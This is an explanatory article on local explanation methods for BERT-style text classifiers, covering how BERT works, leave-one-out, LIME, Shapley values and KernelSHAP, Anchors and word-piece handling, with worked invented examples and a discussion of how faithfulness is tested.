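# Explaining BERT and Similar Language Models with Local Explanations

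## BERT, local explanations and how they are judged

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, rather than writing text as a chatbot does. A small layer on top can use those numbers to sort texts into classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, or spam and ordinary mail. Such a classifier returns a label and a probability, but no reasons for them.

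Local explanations usually try to give the reasons for a model's predictions one at a time. A program changes the words of the text, records how the predicted probability changes, and calculates a score for each word. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, so they were not designed for BERT. Whether they suit it depends partly on how BERT processes words and partly on what people want from an explanation.

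### How BERT reads a text

BERT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses only the encoder.

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Explanations therefore sometimes score pieces of words, and someone has to decide whether to add those scores up. A special token, [CLS], goes at the front, and a separator token marks where a text ends. Each token then becomes a vector, with 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the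 two original models. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or the second text when the input is a pair. At this point, "bank" in fifth position has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans.

Self-attention changes that. For every token *i*, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ measures how much token *j* matters to token *i*, and a softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1. The output for token *i* is the average of all the values under those weights:

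$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, which would push nearly all the weight onto a single token and leave the training procedure with almost no gradient to follow; dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps them in check. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the same operation reads

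$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The sum over *j* covers the whole text, on both sides of token *i*. GPT-style models set $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero for every later token because they are trained to predict the next token. BERT has no such restriction, so in "the bank of the river" the vector for "bank" can depend on "river". Because the weights for each token sum to 1, removing a word redistributes its share among the others, which changes the outputs for tokens that were not themselves edited.

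BERT-base runs twelve of these calculations in parallel in every layer. Each of these "heads" has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers. The layer joins the twelve results, adds them to the token's previous vector and normalises the sum. It then passes the result through a small feed-forward network that treats each position separately, and adds and normalises again. The next layer repeats these steps on the new vectors. BERT-base has 12 layers and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, 16 heads and 340 million parameters. Both accept at most 512 tokens, including special tokens. The last layer's output for a token is its contextual representation, a vector that depends on every other token in the text.

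### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by picking 15% of the tokens in each text at random and having the model recover them from the rest. Training it to predict the next word would not have worked, because BERT sees the text on both sides of a word, so the next word is already in its input. When "hairy" was picked in "my dog is hairy", the model received "my dog is [MASK]" 80% of the time, a random substitute such as "my dog is apple" 10% of the time, and the original sentence 10% of the time.

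BERT is trained with this mixture because [MASK] never appears when people use the model later, so a model that had learned to make predictions only at a [MASK] would work poorly. With the mixture, BERT cannot distinguish the tokens it will have to predict, or the random replacements, from the rest, so it has to keep a usable representation of every token. During pretraining, about 12% of tokens were [MASK] and 1.5% were random words, whereas a perturbation method may hide half the text at once.

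In a second task, trained at the same time, the model received two passages and had to predict from the [CLS] vector whether the second followed the first in the original text. It did in half of the pairs. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

To turn the pretrained model into a classifier, a developer adds one layer and continues training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. If *C* is the final [CLS] vector and *K* the number of classes, the new layer is a *K*-by-768 matrix *W*, and the class probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$. With two classes, *W* has 1,536 weights. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the pretrained parameters, so two classifiers built from the same BERT model can rely on different words. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any task in their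 paper.

The classifier sees nothing but *C*. Whatever influence "wonderful" has on the verdict must have travelled into the [CLS] position through the attention layers.

An explanation also needs a single number to explain, either the probability of the predicted class or the log odds. For two-class problems, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the log odds, $\log\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)}$, which equals the difference between the two raw outputs before the softmax. The choice affects how much each word appears to matter. A word that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.59 and a word that raises it from 0.90 to 0.99 each add 0.09, but in log odds the first adds about 0.4 and the second about 2.4.

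### BERT's relatives, and what people use them for

RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training, with larger batches and no next-sentence task. DistilBERT (2019) is a compressed copy of BERT with 66 million parameters. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) made larger changes in ModernBERT, described in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English text, including code, and it accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Its pretraining drops the next-sentence task and masks 30% of the tokens, up from 15% in BERT. It encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a position vector. Each token attends to the whole text in every third layer and to a sliding window of 128 tokens in the others. The two versions have 149 and 395 million parameters, and both keep the [CLS] token, so most of the description above still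 applies to them.

Encoders still do much of the bulk work around generative models, which get most of the attention in 2026. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) lists the search step that fetches documents for a generative model, the filtering of its training data, and the reward models that score its answers during training. Encoders are also still used for plain classification, largely because they are cheap. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) puts the cost of sorting a million news items by topic at $6 to $10 with fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT, and at $276 to $1,272 with two prompted generative models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. The encoders were also more accurate on that task.

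Running a fine-tuned encoder on one's own machine also makes it easier to explain its predictions with perturbation methods. These methods measure how a numerical score changes when the input is altered, and they need that score thousands of times. A local encoder provides class probabilities, while a commercial interface often returns only a label.

### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation explains why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. For text, it usually gives each word a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes such a method as taking a model *f* and an input *x* with *d* features, and returning *d* numbers that divide the credit or blame for $f(x)$ among the features.

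In an invented example, a BERT classifier gives the restaurant review "The service was slow but the food was wonderful" a 0.90 probability of being positive. An explanation might assign +0.50 to "wonderful", +0.10 to "but", −0.05 to "slow" and roughly zero to the other words.

A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all its inputs. It might be a list of the words that count most towards "positive" across a collection of reviews, or a set of rules that reproduces most of the model's decisions. "Wonderful" would rank high on that list. But in "Wonderful, another hour of my life gone", a good classifier should treat the word as weak evidence for "positive" or even as evidence for "negative", and only a local explanation can show this. However, a local explanation covers only one text and may not hold for another review, even one that shares most of its words.

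A local explanation can give each word a score, show the smallest edit that changes the prediction, or show the most similar training example. The popular perturbation methods produce word scores without looking inside the model. LIME fits a simple stand-in model to the classifier's outputs on altered texts. Methods built on Shapley values average how much the output changes when a word is added to many partial versions of the text.

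Every feature-attribution method has to define what it means for a word to be absent. It can delete "wonderful", replace it with [MASK], or substitute another word, and each choice tests something different about the classifier. Sarpong and Commey write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### Five senses in which an explanation method might apply to BERT

In the weakest sense, an explanation method works if it runs. This is nearly always true and means very little. LIME needs only a program that takes a text and returns a number, so it would produce word scores even if the program returned random numbers.

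A more demanding sense is that the scores are stable. Many methods alter the text at random, so two runs on the same review should give roughly the same scores. Stability can also concern similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reason that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar, then differing explanations for two such inputs and decisions cannot both be right. They add that this is awkward to check for language. A tester can brighten a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, but even the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole word or character, which may change the meaning. Stability also does not prove that the scores are correct, since a method that scored each word by its number of letters would be perfectly stable.

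Another criterion is faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on. Most people have this criterion in mind, but they routinely confuse it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a human reader. Suppose a film-review classifier has learned that reviews naming a certain director tend to be favourable. A faithful explanation would rank the director's name highest, even though that looks silly, while one that highlighted "moving" and "superb" would be plausible but false. The worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who consults a program's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, reads a plausible explanation, and wrongly assumes it shows what the forecast was based on.

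Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Comparing the top-scored words with words that human annotators marked as evidence cannot test it either. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets with such annotations, counts that agreement as a measure of plausibility and uses separate measures for faithfulness. A method also has to explain the model's mistakes, and in those cases the words people marked support a different answer from the one the model gave.

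Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and a critic can always find an input where the omission matters. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems right, and it means there is no single answer to whether local explanations of BERT are faithful.

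Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness. It measures how closely a simple stand-in model's predictions match the real model's outputs on altered inputs. Word scores imply such a stand-in even when the method never builds one. If "wonderful" has a score of 0.50, removing it should lower the probability by 0.50. For the restaurant review, the scores predict that removing both "wonderful" and "but" lowers the probability by 0.60, from 0.90 to 0.30. If the classifier's actual output is 0.25, the stand-in is off by 0.05 on that altered text. A small average error over many altered texts means high fidelity.

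High fidelity is good evidence of faithfulness only if models that behave alike also reason alike, which Jacovi and Goldberg list as an assumption. In a collection of reviews where "wonderful" always comes with an exclamation mark, two classifiers could agree on every review even though one relies on the word and the other on the punctuation. Testing them on altered texts would reveal the difference only if the alterations changed one cue without the other. Conversely, an explanation may rank the words correctly by importance but still have low fidelity, because the effects of words do not simply add up and its numbers therefore predict the outputs badly.

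Last, an explanation may help a person predict the model's output, catch its errors, or repair it. In one version of the test, people see the text and the explanation and guess what the model will decide without access to it. Helping people in these ways does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

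### Testing faithfulness by removing words

There is no record of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so tests of faithfulness are proxies. Each relies on its own assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes validating these tests as an open problem. Most tests of word scores are based on the idea that removing the words an explanation marks as important should weaken the model's prediction.

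DeYoung and colleagues turned this into a pair of measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class *j* for the text *x*, and let *r* be the top-scored words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words and *r* alone is the text with nothing else left. Comprehensiveness is the fall in confidence when the top-scored words go, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only they stay, and it should be low. The second name trips people up, since a high "sufficiency" means that the words were not sufficient.

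In the earlier restaurant review example, where the probability is 0.90, two competing explanations each highlight two words. All the figures are made up.

| Top-scored words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", "but" | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| "service", "food" | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first explanation scores better on both measures. Either can also be negative. A comprehensiveness of −0.03 would mean that the classifier grew more confident after the text the explanation marked as important was removed, which would count against the explanation.

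DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words that count as "top" in two ways. One is to take the average number that human annotators marked in the same dataset. The other is to repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results, so that the score reflects how well the words are ordered and not just where a single cut-off falls. They also compute both measures for random scores. Without that baseline, a figure like 0.20 is hard to interpret, since some models lose confidence whichever words are removed.

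Both measures work poorly when words are redundant. If a review contains "wonderful" and "delicious" and either word alone is enough to determine the prediction, removing one changes little, so an explanation that correctly names it gets a poor comprehensiveness score. The two words do not contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list such independence between parts of the input as an assumption behind word scores and the removal tests that check them, though they do not discuss redundancy. They decline to endorse this assumption themselves, but report that researchers rely on it.

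The altered text causes a different problem. "The service was slow the food was" is ungrammatical and probably unlike anything that a classifier fine-tuned on whole reviews was trained on. The drop in probability to 0.25 may be due to the loss of "wonderful", or to the model behaving erratically on an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data.

The remove-and-retrain test avoids this problem. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it under the name ROAR, and most of its users work with images, but the steps also apply to text. ROAR first uses the explanation method to score the words in every training and test text, then removes the top-scored tenth from each. It trains a new model from the same starting point on the shortened training texts, measures its accuracy on the shortened test texts, and repeats the process with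 larger shares removed. Because the new model was trained on texts with similar gaps, a large loss of accuracy means that the removed words carried information the task needed. The original protocol trains five models for every method and every share to average out random variation between training runs, so the number of models grows quickly.

Retraining achieves this, but the test no longer evaluates the deployed classifier whose prediction needed explaining. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it measures a series of new models, so it shows how well a method finds the informative features of a dataset. If the deployed classifier relied on a director's name while the rest of the review held plenty of other evidence, a perfectly faithful explanation would identify the name. But once the name was removed, the retrained model would learn from the other evidence, and accuracy would hardly change.

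The gaps can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that a retrained image classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. In text, a method might tend to pick the last word of negative reviews and the first word of positive ones. A model retrained with [MASK] in those places could infer the label from the mask's position, so accuracy would stay high and the method would fail the test however well it had chosen the words. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, which spread importance over neighbouring parts of the input.

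## From altered texts to word scores

Perturbation methods differ in which altered texts they give the classifier and in how they turn its outputs into word scores. These differences can change a word's score from positive to negative.

Let *N* be the set of all *d* words in a text, and let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when only the words in the set *S* remain. Then $v(N)$ is the prediction to explain, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output for a text with no words. The values of *v* depend on the removal method, for example on whether [MASK] replaces each removed word, but the calculations below are the same for every method.

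An invented classifier shows how the methods differ. It gives the text "not good" and its three altered versions these probabilities of being positive:

| Words that remain | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.3 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

"Good" alone strongly suggests a favourable review and "not" alone weakly suggests an unfavourable one, but "not good" makes the review clearly unfavourable.

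### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one word at a time and puts it back before removing the next. A word's score is the difference it makes to the full text:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For "good" this is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and for "not" it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so both words count against a positive classification. The negative score for "good" is correct for this classifier, though it may look odd, because the classifier rates "not good" (0.1) lower than "not" alone (0.3).

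A leave-one-out score therefore measures how much the output would change if that word were deleted and the rest of the text stayed the same. The scores do not have to add up to any particular total. Here they sum to −1.0, although the probability for "not good" is only 0.4 below the probability for an empty text. For redundant words, like "wonderful" and "delicious" in the earlier example, the scores instead understate their combined effect, because both are near zero.

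### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at once and fits a linear model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it as a search for the simple model *g* that best imitates the classifier *f* near the text *x*:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

*G* is the set of simple models to choose from. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error of *g* on altered texts, weighted by $\pi_x$, which is larger for texts closer to the original. The term $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, *g* is a linear function of which words are present, and $\Omega$ rules out any model that uses more than *K* words.

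In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe how the LIME software works by default. If a text has *d* distinct words, LIME picks a random whole number *s* from 1 to *d*, then removes *s* randomly chosen distinct words and all their repetitions. In the restaurant review "The service was slow but the food was wonderful", removing "was" removes both instances. LIME does this 5,000 times. Every value of *s* is equally likely, so an empty text is as likely as a text missing only one distinct word.

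LIME then weights the altered texts. The weight comes from the cosine distance between two lists of ones and zeros, one for the original text and one marking which words remain. It turns out to depend only on *t*, the share of distinct words removed:

$$\pi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a text missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02.

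Last comes a weighted regression. With $y_i$ the classifier's output for altered text *i*, and $z_{ij}$ equal to 1 if word *j* remains in it and 0 otherwise, LIME finds

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of word *j*. The last term keeps the coefficients small, but Mardaoui and Garreau point out that it has little effect at the default $\lambda = 1$, since the sum before it has thousands of terms. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select *K* words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, then refit the model on those words alone.

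A LIME score of 0.3 for "wonderful" means that the output tends to be 0.3 higher for altered texts that contain the word than for otherwise similar texts that don't, with more weight given to texts closer to the original. The score is a slope fitted to thousands of outputs, whereas a leave-one-out score is the difference between two outputs.

Even rough slopes of this kind can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier was a support vector machine that ignored word order, so this success is weak evidence that LIME works on BERT. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model is highly non-linear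 even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered texts and showing users the result.

With "not good" there are only four possible texts, so the fit is easy to do by hand. Giving all four the same weight produces

$$g = 0.65 + 0.1\, z_{\text{good}} - 0.5\, z_{\text{not}}$$

"Good" now has a positive score. The linear model predicts 0.65 for the empty text, 0.15 for "not", 0.75 for "good" and 0.25 for "not good", and misses every one of the four outputs by 0.15. No choice of coefficients would fit them all, because the words interact:

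$$v(\{\text{not, good}\}) - v(\{\text{not}\}) - v(\{\text{good}\}) + v(\varnothing) = 0.1 - 0.3 - 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.6$$

The −0.6 is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. A linear model has no term for this difference, so least squares with equal weights spreads it evenly over the four texts.

Weighting the texts changes the scores. Under LIME's default formula, "not good" has a weight of 1, each single word 0.50 and the empty text about 0.0003. The empty text therefore has almost no effect on the regression, which fits the other three almost perfectly. It gives "good" −0.2 and "not" −0.8, the same as leave-one-out. As the bandwidth increases, the score of "good" rises, and it turns positive at a bandwidth of about 0.66. A two-word text is an extreme case, since removing one word removes half the text, but Mardaoui and Garreau found the same change of sign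 in a real document. LIME gave "came" a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. For text, the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in a random order and noting how much the output changes as each one arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

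$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders } \sigma}\left[v(P_i^{\sigma} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\sigma})\right]$$

where $P_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of words that arrive before word *i* in the order $\sigma$. Many orders put the same words ahead of *i*, so the sum can also run over sets:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. Adding "good" first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, while adding it second lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1. The average of +0.4 and −0.2 is +0.1. Adding "not" lowers the probability by 0.2 when it is added first and by 0.8 when it is added second, which averages −0.5. Whichever word is added first, every partial text keeps its words in their original order.

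The two scores add up to −0.4, the difference between the full text and the empty one. This always holds, and it is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use to justify Shapley values:

- Local accuracy: the scores plus the output for an empty text equal the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input scores zero.
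- Consistency: if the model changes so that a word adds at least as much as before to every set of other words, its score does not fall.

They prove that among explanations that add up a constant and one fixed contribution per word, only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a strong argument for Shapley values over other additive scores, but it does not show that an additive score describes the classifier well. The theorem also takes *v* as given, so two people who use different removal methods can both compute Shapley values correctly and get different numbers.

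An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ sets of words, which is more than a million for a text of 20 words. Permutation sampling instead shuffles the words at random, adds them one by one, records how much each word changes the output, and repeats this with new shuffles. Each word's average change is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The changes within any one shuffle sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, because each step starts where the last one ended, so even estimates from a single shuffle satisfy local accuracy.

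KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, obtains the same values from a regression like LIME's. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They asked which weights would make the coefficients of the linear fit equal the Shapley values, and found that a text with $|S|$ remaining words needs the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

In a ten-word text, this formula gives a weight of 0.1 to an altered text with one word left or one word missing, and about 0.0014 to one with five words left. LIME's weights fall steadily as more words are removed, but these weights are symmetric. A nearly empty text counts as much as a nearly complete one because a word's effect matters equally whether it is added early or late. The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text. KernelSHAP treats these infinite weights as constraints, so the fitted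 model has to match the original model's outputs for both texts exactly.

For "not good", the constraints set the constant to 0.5 and the sum of the two scores to −0.4. Taken alone, the single-word texts would give +0.4 for "good" and −0.2 for "not", which sum to +0.2. That is 0.6 too much, so least squares subtracts half of the excess from each score, leaving +0.1 and −0.5. The model is exact for "not good" and for the empty text, and is off by 0.3 for each single word. The equally weighted fit had the same two scores but a different constant. The scores from the two fits match for any two-word text. With three or more words, equal weights usually give different scores, and game theorists call these equally weighted scores Banzhaf values. Sarpong and Commey describe Banzhaf values as an average over sets of players, whereas the Shapley value averages over orders of arrival.

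Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, so its scores can violate local accuracy or consistency. In the example, these weights gave scores that sum to −1.0.

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) estimated Shapley values for fine-tuned BERT classifiers with both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, replacing each missing token with the padding token. They note that permutation sampling has to work through each token order step by step, while KernelSHAP can process its altered texts in parallel and get every score from one regression. With too few samples, either method's scores vary from run to run.

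### Why "good" changes sign

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Linear fit with LIME's default weights | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Linear fit with equal weights | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value, KernelSHAP | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

All of these numbers are correct. The effect of "good" is +0.4 without "not" and −0.2 with it. Leave-one-out measures only the second effect, because the text contains "not". The Shapley value averages the two.

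*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that leave-one-out scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. If every word had the same effect regardless of the rest of the text, all orders would give the same change and the two methods would agree. Disagreement between the methods is therefore a sign that words interact, and more samples would not remove it.

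Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with the function $x_1x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Each input gets a credit of one half if the starting point is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, but the second input gets all the credit if the starting point is $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The credits change with the starting point even though the function and its output stay the same.

Deleting "good" would raise the probability of a favourable review from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the word's Shapley value is +0.1. A reader who mistakes that value for the effect of deletion would therefore expect a change in the wrong direction. Leave-one-out is the right method for predicting the effect of a single edit, while Shapley values are better suited to dividing the whole difference between the predictions for the full text and an empty text among the words. Neither set of scores shows that the effect of "good" changes sign depending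 on whether "not" is present, which would take a second number for the interaction between the two words.

### Anchors

Anchors explains a prediction with a rule instead of a sum of scores: as long as certain words are in the text, the classifier will almost always give the same label. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) designed the method partly to address a problem with LIME, their earlier method: its scores don't show which other texts they apply to. For a classifier they trained on reviews, LIME gave "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad". In another sentence, with "not good", the word was unfavourable, so a reader who had seen only the first score might have misjudged its effect.

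A rule *A* is a set of words from the original text *x*. Its precision is the probability that an altered text *z* which still contains those words receives the same label:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(z) = f(x)}\big]$$

*D* is the process that generates altered texts. The default version for text does not leave gaps. It replaces words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, preferring those with similar meanings. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95. Precision comes from a sample, so the method requires the rule to pass this threshold with high probability:

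$$P(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge 0.95) \ge 1 - \delta$$

with $\delta = 0.05$ in the paper's experiments. Among the anchors it finds, the method prefers the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all altered texts that the rule applies to.

The search starts from an empty rule and tries adding each word in turn. To avoid testing every candidate on thousands of texts, a bandit algorithm (a procedure for dividing trials among uncertain options) uses most of the samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The search keeps the ten best rules and tries adding another word to each in the next round. It needs only the classifier's labels, so Anchors also works with a commercial interface that doesn't return probabilities.

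If removed words disappear, "not" alone is an anchor for "negative" in the invented "not good" classifier, since both texts that contain it score below 0.5. Replacing words instead of deleting them could produce "not bad". If the classifier rates that text as positive, the anchor must include both "not" and "good". Ribeiro and colleagues report this kind of result for their own classifier, where "not bad" almost guaranteed a positive label and "not good" a negative one. Such a rule can express an interaction between words, which a list of word scores cannot.

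Anchors also tends to produce overly specific rules for predictions near the boundary between two labels. At the extreme, a rule contains the whole text, which makes it always valid but uninformative. In a census data example from the paper, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor had nine conditions, which together applied to hardly anyone else. The paper suggests that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

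### Tokens, words or sentences

So far the units have been words, but BERT takes tokens as input. *More Than Words* (2021) describes the version of SHAP that works directly on tokens. Its features are the tokens produced by the model's own tokenizer, and their scores plus the output for an empty input add up to the predicted score of the class. This is convenient, but most readers don't want a score for half of "flightless". Removing "##less" also leaves "flight", a different word, so the score of "##less" partly measures the effect of swapping one word for another.

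A common way to score a word that has been split into pieces is to add up the pieces' scores, but the result depends on the method. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if "flight", "##less" and "bird" are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each of the three tokens has a Shapley value of one third, so "flightless" gets two thirds and "bird" one third. If "flightless" is a single unit instead, the two words get one half each. Splitting the word therefore raises its score, even though the classifier is the same. The sum is worse with leave-one-out. Each piece scores 1, so "flightless" gets 2, although deleting the whole word lowers the output by only 1.

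Grouping the pieces before altering the text is better. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) does this with TransSHAP, an adaptation of KernelSHAP to BERT. According to the paper, SHAP's software did not then support models that read pieces of words. TransSHAP first splits a sentence into words, emojis and selected punctuation marks, and gives each distinct fragment a number. KernelSHAP works on these numbers as it would on the columns of a table. For each altered version KernelSHAP generates, a function turns the numbers back into text, runs BERT's tokenizer on it and returns the class probabilities. Because KernelSHAP never handles the word pieces, each score belongs to a whole word.

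Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated the method on a BERT model fine-tuned on 87,428 English tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The model was right 66.6% of the time. In their example of a negative tweet, "hate" contributed strongly to the prediction and "lol" counted slightly against it. They also showed the scores as bars in sentence order, whereas LIME and SHAP sort words by the size of their scores. In a survey of 38 people, mostly researchers and doctoral students with some experience of classifiers, this layout averaged 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for LIME's and 2.42 for SHAP's. However, 54.3% ranked LIME first overall, while 40.0% chose TransSHAP. The survey compared displays of one example and did not test whether the scores were faithful.

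The units can also be larger, such as whole sentences. A ten-sentence review then has only 1,024 altered versions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values, and every remaining sentence is still grammatical. However, the scores are less detailed. A score for "The food was not good" is easy to interpret, but it does not show which words the classifier used.

### Mardaoui and Garreau's proofs about LIME

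LIME became popular without any guarantee that its scores were right, even for simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau provided the first such guarantee for text, in three steps.

The first result is that, for any model with bounded output, the LIME scores approach a fixed set of numbers as the sample of altered texts grows. The theorem also gives a sample size that is certain to be large enough, but it is too large to use in practice. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, so for 30 distinct words and the default bandwidth it exceeds $10^{80}$. In the paper's experiments, the default sample of 5,000 texts already gave scores close to the predicted ones.

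The second result is a formula for the numbers that the scores approach. It simplifies when the bandwidth is wide and the text has many distinct words:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\Big(\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid j \in S] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid k \in S]\Big)$$

The first term is the average output over the altered texts that contain word *j*. The second is the same average for a typical word. A word therefore scores highly if the output tends to be higher when it is present than when other words are. The formula is linear in the model, so if a classifier is the sum of two simpler ones, each word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for those two.

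The third step applies the formula to models simple enough that it is clear what the scores should be. One class is small decision trees that check for particular words. The paper's example returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". The proofs show that words the tree uses get large scores and all others get scores near zero. For a long review and a wide bandwidth, the formula gives about 0.7 to "food" and 0.2 to each of the other two, whereas their Shapley values are two thirds for "food" and one sixth for each of the others. LIME finds the right words, but the three scores don't show that "about" has no effect without "everything".

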